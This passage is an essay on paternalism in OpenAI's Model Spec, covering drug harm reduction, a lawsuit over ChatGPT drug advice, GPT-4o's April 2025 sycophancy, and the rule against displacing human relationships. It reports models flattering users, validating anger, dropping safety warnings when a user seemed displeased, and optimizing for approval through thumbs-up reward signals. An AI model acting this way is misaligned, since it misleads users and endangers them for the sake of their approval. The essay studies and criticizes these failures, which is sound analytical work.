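| Mention a conflict with the user's long-term goals (fentanyl) | Guideline | Yes, even implicitly |
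| Give information but no definitive medical, legal or financial advice | Developer | No, but a developer can |
| Try to prevent imminent physical harm (chainsaw, knife) | Root | No |
| Give no detailed instructions for illicit or dangerous activities | Root | No |
| Do not facilitate illicit behavior | Root | No |

In October 2026 OpenAI changed its description of what root rules are for. Mowshowitz reports that the new version emphasizes preventing physical harm less, and protecting private information and obeying the law more. He considers this a bad change, though most of the key elements appear in both versions.

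### Four reasons for caution

If a model withholds an answer from an informed adult who wants it, only because it could hurt them, that is paternalistic. But OpenAI has other reasons for caution that can also lead a model to refuse.

The model has very little information about the person. It cannot examine a dizzy user or determine what is in a pill. The US Drug Enforcement Administration has found counterfeit pills containing anywhere from 0.02 to 5.1 milligrams of fentanyl, so one pill can be more than 250 times as strong as another that looks the same. Even a pharmacologist could not give reliable dosing advice for such pills, so refusing to guess is honest rather than paternalistic. It would be paternalistic for the model to withhold a reasonable estimate for the user's own good when the user understands how uncertain it is.

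Another reason is harm to other people. OpenAI forbids a precise recipe for methamphetamine, whoever asks, but allows a general overview of the drug and its dangers. Someone with a recipe can supply a neighborhood, and making the drug can cause fires and poison the people next door. Nothing in the fentanyl example suggests a danger to others, but there would be one if the user mentioned driving to work afterward.

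OpenAI also has to protect itself from lawsuits. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. A company that avoids definitive medical advice for fear of such suits is protecting its own interests, so its caution does not meet Dworkin's third condition for paternalism.

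OpenAI does not say how much each reason counts, but the authority levels suggest that the main worries are ignorance about the user and liability. Any developer can remove the rule on professional advice, which would be strange if the rule existed mainly to protect users from bad decisions. Both worries are smaller for a developer such as a hospital, which knows who is using its software and has its own professionals to answer for the results.

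### Harm reduction

Public health workers have long worked with people in the fentanyl user's situation. Many practice harm reduction, which means trying to make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop, though the workers may hope they do. They hand out clean needles, test drugs for contaminants, and distribute naloxone, a medicine that can reverse an opioid overdose.

There is good evidence for some of these measures. In 2011, Brandon Marshall and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet* of Vancouver's supervised injection site, where nurses can respond to overdoses. After the site opened, the rate of fatal overdoses fell by 35 percent within 500 meters of it, compared with 9 percent in the rest of the city. In 2013, Alexander Walley and colleagues found that Massachusetts communities with naloxone programs had lower rates of opioid overdose deaths than those without.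 The rate was 27 percent lower where few people had been trained and 46 percent lower where more had.

The usual objection is that people take more risks when the risks are less dangerous. The economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee found more opioid-related emergency room visits and thefts, and no overall fall in deaths, after American states passed laws widening access to naloxone. Other researchers dispute their methods. Doleac and Mukherjee also studied changes in the law, whereas Walley's team studied programs that trained drug users and people close to them. The conflicting findings are a reason to judge each measure on its own evidence.

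The case for harm reduction is in one respect stronger for a chatbot than for a friend. A friend can delay a smoker's next cigarette by hiding the pack, but a fentanyl user still has the drug after a chatbot refuses to answer. Withholding safety information protects the user only if it discourages use, which seems unlikely for someone who already takes fentanyl twice a week.

Under the 2025 text, a model can give much of this information. It can explain that opioids, alcohol and sedatives such as Xanax all slow breathing and are especially dangerous together, say what naloxone does, and advise against using alone. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI also promises "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". This promise is one of its red-line principles, which Mowshowitz found unchanged in October 2026.

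OpenAI's rules treat doses differently. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, OpenAI tells the model to leave out step-by-step instructions and calculations that could increase the risk of harm. It also lists incorrect medication dosages as an example of a dangerous error. If a user plans to take ecstasy tonight and asks how much is too much, a harm reduction service might give a range and urge them to start at the low end. A model following the 2025 rules could warn about overheating and dangerous combinations, but probably should not recommend an amount. Even a supporter of harm reduction could defend this restriction, because people can treat an upper limit as a target.

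OpenAI's rule on illicit behavior treats help with a declared illicit purpose as endorsement, which is harder to reconcile with harm reduction. A nurse who hands over a clean needle would deny that she is endorsing heroin. The fentanyl user admits to what is probably a crime and still gets an answer, presumably because they asked about the dangers and not for help taking the drug. But many useful questions involve both. Someone who asks how long to wait after drinking before taking a sedative wants to take the sedative and avoid an overdose.

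The approved fentanyl answer contains very little harm reduction. It mentions "safer alternatives" and treatment without naming any, and it leaves out naloxone. It could have added that methadone and buprenorphine are established treatments for opioid addiction. In 2017, Luis Sordo and colleagues pooled studies of more than 100,000 patients and found that patients died about a third as often during methadone treatment as after leaving it. Naming these medicines would give the user a reason to make the appointment, and a doctor would still decide what to prescribe.

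### How accurately chatbots answer

Harm reduction depends on accurate information. In *HRIPBench* (2025), Kaixuan Wang and colleagues tested language models on 2,160 questions that people who use drugs might ask. The models had to recognize when use was unsafe, supply quantities, and judge the risks of combining substances. Leading models of the time struggled, and some of their mistakes could have seriously endangered a user. Newer models may well do better, but these results support OpenAI's caution about numbers in autumn 2025.

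Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested for a different failure by posing as 13-year-olds. According to their August 2025 report, *Fake Friend*, ChatGPT gave them a party plan that combined alcohol with several illegal drugs. The combinations were dangerous, so the plan would be bad advice for adults too. The researchers also collected 1,200 answers to 60 prompts and classified 53 percent of them as harmful. That figure is not a failure rate for drug questions, because the prompts also covered self-harm and eating disorders. It also doesn't directly apply to adults, for whom some of the same information could be legitimate.

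### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died in May 2025 after taking Xanax, alcohol and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court on May 12, 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026).

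Nelson began using ChatGPT in 2023, while he was in high school, for homework and computer problems. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* says that he later asked about using drugs safely and that ChatGPT at first refused to answer. His parents allege that it later began answering, and that he died following the "exact medical advice GPT-4o had provided and approved". GPT-4o is a model OpenAI released in May 2024. His parents say that on May 31, 2025, ChatGPT advised him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* adds that, by their account, he received no warning of the risk.

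The parents call ChatGPT a defective product and want damages. Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death* reports that they also want a pause of ChatGPT Health, a feature OpenAI had recently launched to help people with medical questions. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in teen overdose*, it responded that the model involved is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

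These are one side's allegations, and a single death is little evidence of how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice. But if they are accurate, deference to an adult's choices does not excuse the answer. Nelson wanted relief from nausea. Since 2016, American regulators have required their strongest warning about combining opioid medicines with benzodiazepines, the class that includes Xanax. Someone who doesn't know that a nausea remedy could stop his breathing is like the man at Mill's unsafe bridge, and even the strictest anti-paternalist would want him warned.

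The case is weaker evidence on whether ChatGPT should discuss drugs at all. ChatGPT refused at first, and one could conclude that it should have kept refusing. A harm reduction worker would say that he needed someone to tell him plainly not to mix these substances, since the early refusals evidently did not end his interest in drugs.

According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son*, the parents also allege in their complaint that GPT-4o quickly reversed its advice when Nelson expressed even mild displeasure, which let him get past warnings by doubting them. Under OpenAI's guideline, an adult who has heard that two drugs are dangerous together can tell the model to stop repeating the warning, but his annoyance is not evidence that the combination is safe.

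## GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025: user approval as a measure of benefit

Nelson's parents allege that GPT-4o dropped its warnings when their son seemed displeased. OpenAI had already admitted to a similar fault in the model. In late April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. The alleged advice about Xanax came a month later, so it did not come from the withdrawn version.

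AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate its answers instead of improving the answers. Praise is not sycophantic if the work deserves it.

### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. In one widely shared conversation, a user proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a novelty gift, and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model also validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

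On Sunday Altman wrote on X that recent updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations of the flattery. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It added that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. The second, published on May 2, gave more detail about training and testing.

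### What changed in training

OpenAI turns a raw language model into ChatGPT by training it first on examples of ideal answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it.

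The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

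OpenAI did not say what its primary signal measures or how heavily it weights each signal. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites the episode as an example of a model departing from the Spec and notes that OpenAI disclosed little about its behavior tests.

### A worked example

Suppose 200 people have each written a novel and ask ChatGPT whether it is ready to send to literary agents. None of the novels is ready. Half the writers get only praise, and the other half get some praise along with two problems to fix first. The figures below are invented.

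| | All praise | Praise and two problems |
|---|---|---|
| Writers who give a thumbs-up that day | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Writers who are glad of the answer a month later | 30 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

In the first row, pure praise is the better answer by 20 points. In the second, it is worse by 45 points, because most of the writers who sent their novels out at once have received rejections. Training makes the better-rated kind of answer more likely, so if OpenAI trains only on the buttons, the model will learn to praise, even if nobody at the company wants that and the model has no intention to please.

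OpenAI used a mixture of signals, so the result depends on their weights. Suppose expert graders score the all-praise answer 0.4 out of 1 and the critical answer 0.8, while the share of thumbs-up gives them 0.9 and 0.7. If the buttons have weight *w* and the graders have the rest, then

- all praise scores 0.4(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.4 + 0.5*w*
- praise and two problems scores 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.7*w* = 0.8 − 0.1*w*

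The two scores are equal when *w* is two-thirds. If the buttons count for 20 percent of the score, the critical answer wins by 0.78 to 0.50. At 50 percent it still wins, by 0.75 to 0.65, but at 70 percent it loses by 0.73 to 0.75. A team that tested only the step from 20 to 50 percent would see the critical answer still winning, and might approve a further small change that reversed the ranking. This is one way changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together.

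In its first account, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which in this example means using the second row. That data is much harder to collect because most people never return to rate month-old advice. The ratings from those who do partly reflect luck, since a good novel can also be rejected.

Researchers had described the underlying problem before April 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, analyzed data in which people had chosen the better of two answers. An answer was more likely to be chosen if it matched the user's views. People, and the automated graders trained on their choices, also sometimes preferred well-written sycophantic answers to correct ones.

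### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of test questions, asks experienced staff to talk with it, and checks its safety. It also runs an A/B test, which gives the model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old model. In April the results of the fixed tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the staff testers said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it among its release checks. The company released the update because users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

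The A/B test was badly suited to finding the fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the product. If user approval had skewed the training, it would probably skew the test in the same direction. The safety checks that could block a release mostly concerned harm done by malicious users, so a model could pass them while harming a well-meaning person by agreeing with everything they said. The remaining check was the expert testers, who weren't seeking advice about their own lives and so had less reason to enjoy the agreement.

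OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to treat personality and other behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also conceded that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent on prompts designed to provoke them. It also said that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction. Many users protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, though they had several reasons besides the loss of flattery.

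### The rule against sycophancy

The update went against a rule OpenAI had already published. Under the heading "Don't be sycophantic", the 2025 Model Spec says the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question or what the user believes. When users ask for a critique of their work, the model should give firm, constructive feedback. It may sympathize with a user's view, but it should not change its own position merely to agree.

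The rule is a user-level default, so a user can switch it off, but only explicitly. Someone who writes "tell me what you like about this story and leave out the rest" should get only praise. This doesn't deceive the writer, who knows the model is leaving out the story's faults. Someone who writes "I worked so hard on this!" has only hinted at wanting praise, and a hint can override a guideline but not a user-level rule. A request to be gentle changes how the model words its criticism, but the model should still tell the writer if the ending doesn't work.

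OpenAI kept this distinction in the October 2026 text. Constantin reports that, under this text, models should not tell people what they seem to want to hear. Newsroom America adds that users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on a guess about what would please them. Presumably, then, a writer who wants only praise can still get it by asking.

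Personalization complicates matters, because a model that remembers a user also has a record of what that user likes to hear. In both the 2025 and 2026 texts, one of OpenAI's red-line principles for ChatGPT is that customization and personalization should never override any principle above the guideline level. A cheerful personality setting should therefore change the model's tone but not its assessment of a business plan. OpenAI has also removed most of its rules on style. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), the new text deliberately leaves many details of style and personality to users' preferences. This gives users more control over warmth, but warmth and agreement are hard to separate in practice. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues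 trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions made more factual errors and were more likely to confirm users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad.

People also change their minds about how much honesty they want. The same Japanese article describes an example from the 2026 text in which a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Ordering it without comment and refusing to order it are both violations, because the first ignores the earlier request and the second gives it too much weight. The model should ask whether the user is deliberately making an exception or would like to wait a little before deciding. By analogy, if a writer asked for merciless criticism in March and asks for only praise in June, the model could check in one sentence whether the writer means to make an exception, and then do as the writer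 says.

The rule against sycophancy is at most weakly paternalistic. It denies people an answer they might enjoy more, partly for their own good, but they can get that answer by asking for it. Unrequested flattery interferes more seriously with autonomy. For example, a novelist who receives false praise decides whether to contact literary agents based on a judgment the model would have made about almost any novel.

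### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

In an August 4, 2025 statement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said it cares more about whether users accomplish what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that it does not aim to hold their attention. It said that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI acknowledged the April update and said it was working to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether users liked an answer in the moment. It also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

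Under the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's models should likewise not pursue engagement or time on site that doesn't benefit the user. This qualification matters because a long conversation can be good for someone. A student may spend three hours on a physics problem and be glad of it, while another user spends three hours being told that all of their former friends were jealous. Usage figures would be the same for both, so OpenAI needs another way to tell which time is beneficial.

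In its August statement, OpenAI says it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits are probably better evidence than a single thumbs-up, since people tend to stop using tools that fail them. But people also return to a chatbot that flatters them, and OpenAI earns subscription fees from those users too.

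The October 2026 passage that warns against paternalism also explains what is wrong with chasing immediate approval. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes, a model that chases approval fails users in situations they did not fully anticipate, where its abilities would be most valuable. OpenAI thus now describes the fault of April 2025 as a failure of helpfulness as well as honesty.

### Experiments on flattering advice

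Whether approval is a good guide to benefit is partly an empirical question, and Myra Cheng and colleagues tested it in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The team selected posts in which the forum's readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side about half the time.

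The team then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read either a flattering or a more critical reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 25 percent more convinced that they were right than those who talked to the other one, and about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The effects in the imagined conflicts were larger.

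Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13 percent more willing to use it again. The last result is awkward for OpenAI because it suggests that flattery can increase return visits as well as thumbs-up ratings. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and the main findings held.

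These experiments measured people's intentions after one conversation and did not follow their relationships over the next year. Some participants may have been right in their real conflicts, so becoming more confident did them no obvious harm. The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence of harm in this respect, because outside readers had judged the person to be at fault.

Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern in political discussions, in three experiments with 3,285 people (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025). Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic one more and considered it less biased. When the team separated two parts of sycophancy, one-sided facts mainly accounted for the change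 in people's views, and validation mainly for their enjoyment. A company could therefore have its chatbot give both sides of the evidence and still keep much of what users enjoy, more than the overall ratings suggest.

### Ratings in real conversations

Sharma returned to the subject in 2026 with Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, in *Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage*. They used an automated classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, for those that could lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their own values. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort value judgments, and one in 6,000 to distort actions. Milder cases occurred in roughly one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. Even the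 lowest of these rates would affect many people on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Users gave more thumbs-up ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. But when there were signs that users had sent a message Claude drafted for them, or had acted on its moral verdict about someone, ratings fell below the usual level, and some of these users expressed regret. Ratings stayed high among users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

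This difference matters for OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. If a message drafted by a chatbot ends a friendship, the sender finds out and can rate the advice poorly. But someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a false conspiracy theory may never learn that it is false, and may still be sincerely grateful a year later. In the example of the novels, waiting a month helps only because rejection letters arrive in the meantime. If the writers had never submitted their manuscripts, those who received only praise might still be glad of it.

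Sharma's team used an automated classifier on the conversations alone, so they could not check what happened in people's lives. Also, few users press the buttons. But unlike the experiments, the study covers ordinary use, and both had results in the same direction.

Later models still have the problem. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that Stanford University researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models rarely invented references. Three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with users. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, which compare two models on the company's own prompts.

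### Satisfaction and well-being

The April update is a counterexample to the idea that ChatGPT benefits people to the extent that they approve of its answers. Some users in the A/B test liked the update, but OpenAI withdrew it on the ground that it was bad for users, and few people would disagree. An objective-list theorist can explain the harm by saying that the novelist, however pleasant she found the praise, lost an accurate understanding of her own work, which is valuable in itself.

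A preference theorist can accept the counterexample and reply that nobody in that tradition equated the two. On a preference theory, a person's life goes better when the things she wants actually happen, which is different from feeling satisfied. The novelist wants agents to accept her book, and false praise makes that less likely even though it raises her hopes. So even an actual-preference theory can condemn the flattery. Her thumbs-up is only evidence of what she wants, and it is poor evidence because she gave it without knowing that the praise was false or what the other answer would have said.

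Informed preferences also explain the results on ratings. People whose false beliefs Claude had reinforced were still satisfied later, but they were no better informed by then, so their later approval counts for no more than their first. Under this version of the theory, what matters is how they would judge the conversation if they knew the truth. Waiting a month or a year to ask them helps only to the extent that they have learned more of the truth in the meantime.

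The theories disagree about a user who knowingly asks for flattery. Suppose a retired man writes poems for pleasure, doesn't want to publish or improve, and tells ChatGPT to say only nice things about them. He understands that the praise will be one-sided and wants it anyway. The Spec lets ChatGPT give it to him. A preference theorist has no objection, and a hedonist would probably approve. An objective-list theorist may think he is missing a chance to develop an ability, though many such lists also include enjoyment.

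The preference theorist's reply is hard to apply because it separates well-being from the figures a company can easily collect. OpenAI can count millions of thumbs-up ratings a day, but not the ratings people would have given if fully informed. It can ask some users again after the results of the model's advice are known, or pay experts to judge answers regardless of whether the user enjoyed them. The experts would need their own view of what is good for a novelist. In April 2025, the testers who had such a view could say only that the model felt slightly off.

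## Attachment to a chatbot: the rule on real-world relationships

Some people come to regard ChatGPT as a friend or a romantic partner. They may understand what it is and want the relationship anyway. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties," which bars the model from taking part in any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful relationships with other people.

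The section has root authority, so neither users nor developers can waive it, even for a companion app. Adults who use fentanyl can tell the model to stop mentioning the danger, but adults can't opt out of this rule even if they would rather have a chatbot than friends.

OpenAI had been preparing for a rule like this. In June 2025 Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behavior, wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that people would form real emotional connections with ChatGPT. She promised more testing and social research, and said the results would shape the Spec. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, the company later began to treat emotional reliance as a safety risk, asked clinicians to help define unhealthy attachment, and trained ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment to itself.

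### Romance, friends and a lonely evening

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user is developing romantic feelings for the model and asks whether that is okay. In the approved answer, the model says that such closeness is natural and that the feelings are fine if they don't affect the user's real-life relationships or lead to withdrawal from "what really matters in life". In the rejected answer, the model says it feels a special connection too and sees the user as other people never could. Neither answer asks the user to give up the feelings. OpenAI objects to the model returning them and ranking itself above other people.

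The approved answer implies that the user could lose sight of what really matters in life, but it doesn't specify what that is. A user who replied that the chatbot *is* what really matters would be disagreeing with OpenAI about values rather than facts.

In another example, a user is thinking of dropping all their friends, who "never understand me anyway". The model should say that a short break can be fine but that talking to nobody could make the user lonelier, and then suggest telling the friends about these feelings. It breaks the rule if it agrees that people let you down and invites the user to rely on it instead. The model favors staying in touch with the friends here, whereas in the same section's break-up example it must leave the decision about the boyfriend entirely to the user. OpenAI apparently wants users to have some close relationships but lets them decide which ones.

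A user who feels a little lonely tonight should get sympathy, an offer to talk and a question about what would help. The approved answer doesn't mention friends or family, so the rule doesn't require the model to tell every lonely user to seek human company. In the rejected answer, the model says it wishes it could hold the user and that talking to them makes it happy.

These examples weaken Elgan's contrast between the teen version of ChatGPT, which is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user, and the adult version. Under the written rules, the model should not volunteer such feelings to adults either.

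### Where permission to flirt ends

The section also bars "proactive flirtation". This is compatible with Altman's statement in September 2025 that ChatGPT should flirt with an adult who asks, because flirting on request is not proactive. Explicit sexual content is still covered by the separate ban on erotica, and a request for flirting in one conversation presumably doesn't allow the model to open a later, unrelated one with an endearment. Users also can't authorize a relationship with the model that damages their ties to other people.

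That last limit is hard to apply. Suppose a woman asks for an hour of flirting every night, and after eight months she has stopped answering her sister's calls. Each request was acceptable when she made it, but the rule concerns the relationship as a whole. "Undermines" also implies that the chatbot caused the change, and she may instead have stopped answering because she and her sister quarreled over their mother's house. A model could detect the change only if it had memory and kept track of her social life, which few adults would welcome.

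The rule is also harder to apply to role-play, which the Spec generally allows. A jealous lover in a story can tell another character to drop his friends without harming anyone. But if the model says the same lines to the user about the user's real friends, the response is hard to distinguish from the answer OpenAI rejects.

### The current wording

The October 2026 text keeps the idea but ties it more closely to what the user wants. 日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site, reports that the model should encourage users to engage with the people around them as far as this fits the users' own goals, and should not become a substitute for human relationships. OpenAI also warns the model not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. The guidance now falls under the value of human agency.

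Because of the qualification about goals, the model has little reason to keep encouraging friendships if a user has decided to live without close friends. The ban on replacing human relationships could still apply. The Japanese article does not give the authority level of the new wording. If OpenAI has moved it below root, an adult may now be able to waive it, which would be a bigger change than the rewording.

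### A desire the user may have lost

The rule is difficult for a preference theorist to defend. Suppose a man wants company on five evenings a week and gets it on three. He starts talking to a chatbot on the empty evenings and then on the others. A year later he wants no company and talks to the chatbot every night. If only the desires he has at the time count, his life has improved, because he used to get three-fifths of what he wanted and now gets all of it. OpenAI's rule implies that losing the desire for company is itself a harm.

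A preference theorist can explain why the *capacity* for friendship deserves protection. Being able to start a conversation or get through a disagreement is useful for almost any plan, and the man may want friends again at sixty. It is harder to explain why the *desire* for friendship deserves protection, because once he no longer wants friends, lacking them doesn't frustrate any of his preferences.

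The theorist could count his earlier wish for company. But people often outgrow wishes, and an engineer who wanted to be a ballerina at age nine is not worse off for having changed her mind. Parfit's global preferences help if the man still has a settled wish for his life as a whole to include other people. If that wish has faded too, the theory again implies that nothing is wrong.

### Adaptive preferences

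Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what a person can get. The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster analyzed such preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox comes to think less of the grapes without noticing that his taste has changed. Elster contrasted this with deliberate character planning, in which a person sets out to want less, as a Stoic might. He thought character planning could be autonomous, unlike the fox's change of mind.

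The user who may give up on friends because they never understand anyway sounds a little like Elster's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A widow who enjoyed forty years of company and now prefers quiet evenings with a chatbot is different, because she still speaks well of what she is giving up. Elster's account fits the man with the empty evenings less well. His friends were never out of reach, and he stopped wanting their company because something easier was available, which is more like acquiring a habit.

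The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum used adaptive preferences to argue against relying on preferences in public policy. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government program encouraged them to see their situation differently. A government that consulted only their preferences would have had little reason to improve their conditions.

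Nussbaum instead proposed a list of capabilities, or things people should be able to do and be, which includes living with and caring for others. She wanted governments to secure each capability but let individuals decide whether to use it, since a person with plenty of food may still choose to fast. By this standard, OpenAI has good reason to protect users' ability to have relationships with other people, but less reason to protect their desire for those relationships.

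A charge of adaptive preference is also easy to abuse. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes pointed out in 2009 that when disabled people say they are satisfied with their lives, others often dismiss this as mere adaptation. Someone who already thinks life with a chatbot is pathetic can dismiss any contented user in the same way.

An informed-preference theorist can try to judge the case without a list, by asking what the man would want if he knew how his desires had changed and could vividly compare an evening with friends and an evening with the chatbot. On this view, nothing is wrong if he would still choose the chatbot, but if he would want his friends back, his present contentment doesn't show that he is well off.

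The answer may depend on when one asks. Before his first conversation, the man might have been appalled by the prospect of losing all interest in his friends, but a year later he might know the same facts and not mind. The theory offers no obvious way to choose between his earlier and later judgments when both are well informed. It does support caution early on, while he still wants his friends and would want to keep wanting them, and OpenAI's rule starts restricting the model at the first message.

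### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI had partly rolled back GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. When it released GPT-5 on August 7, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users protested. Some had lost a tool that suited their work, and others wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days.

Altman discussed the protests on August 10, in the same post where he wrote about treating adult users like adults. He said people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, and that withdrawing models so suddenly had been a mistake. He did not object to people relying heavily on ChatGPT if their satisfaction with life rose over the years. He thought it bad if users felt better after talking to it but were "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being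 (however they define it)".

By that standard, an adult who knowingly gives up friends for a chatbot, and whose own definition of well-being allows for this, has not been harmed. But the rule that OpenAI published eleven weeks later applies whether or not users know what is happening to them, and whatever they consider a good life.

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, and it did. The company explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. A week before the announcement, OpenAI had made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, a newer model, more conversational and reminded users that they could adjust its warmth.

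OpenAI therefore deferred to its users' stated wishes in August and overrode very similar wishes in February. The biggest change in between was that fewer people still used the model. Low usage is a business reason for retiring a model, so the episode is a poor test of paternalism. The retirement was partly paternalistic if OpenAI also wanted to free people from an unhealthy attachment, but OpenAI did not give that as its reason.

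Users' distress at losing GPT-4o is hard to interpret. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users of AI companions grieved after a personality update. Grief shows that the companion mattered to them, but people also grieve for relationships that were bad for them. Whether or not the relationship was good for them, the company causes the pain when it changes or withdraws the model. OpenAI's section on real-world ties restricts how a model may encourage attachment, but gives no guidance on how to end an attachment that has already formed.

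### Studies of loneliness and dependence

Whether companion chatbots weaken human ties is partly an empirical question. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, introduced two studies. In one, OpenAI used automated classifiers to analyze more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were rare, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a large share of them.

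In the other study, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a randomized trial with 981 people, who used ChatGPT for 28 days. The team assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants used it for about five minutes a day and ended the month slightly less lonely, though they socialized slightly less. Differences between the assigned groups were small. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but less emotional dependence.

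People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, and this result drew the most attention. But the team did not assign the amount of use, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused the small average fall in loneliness.

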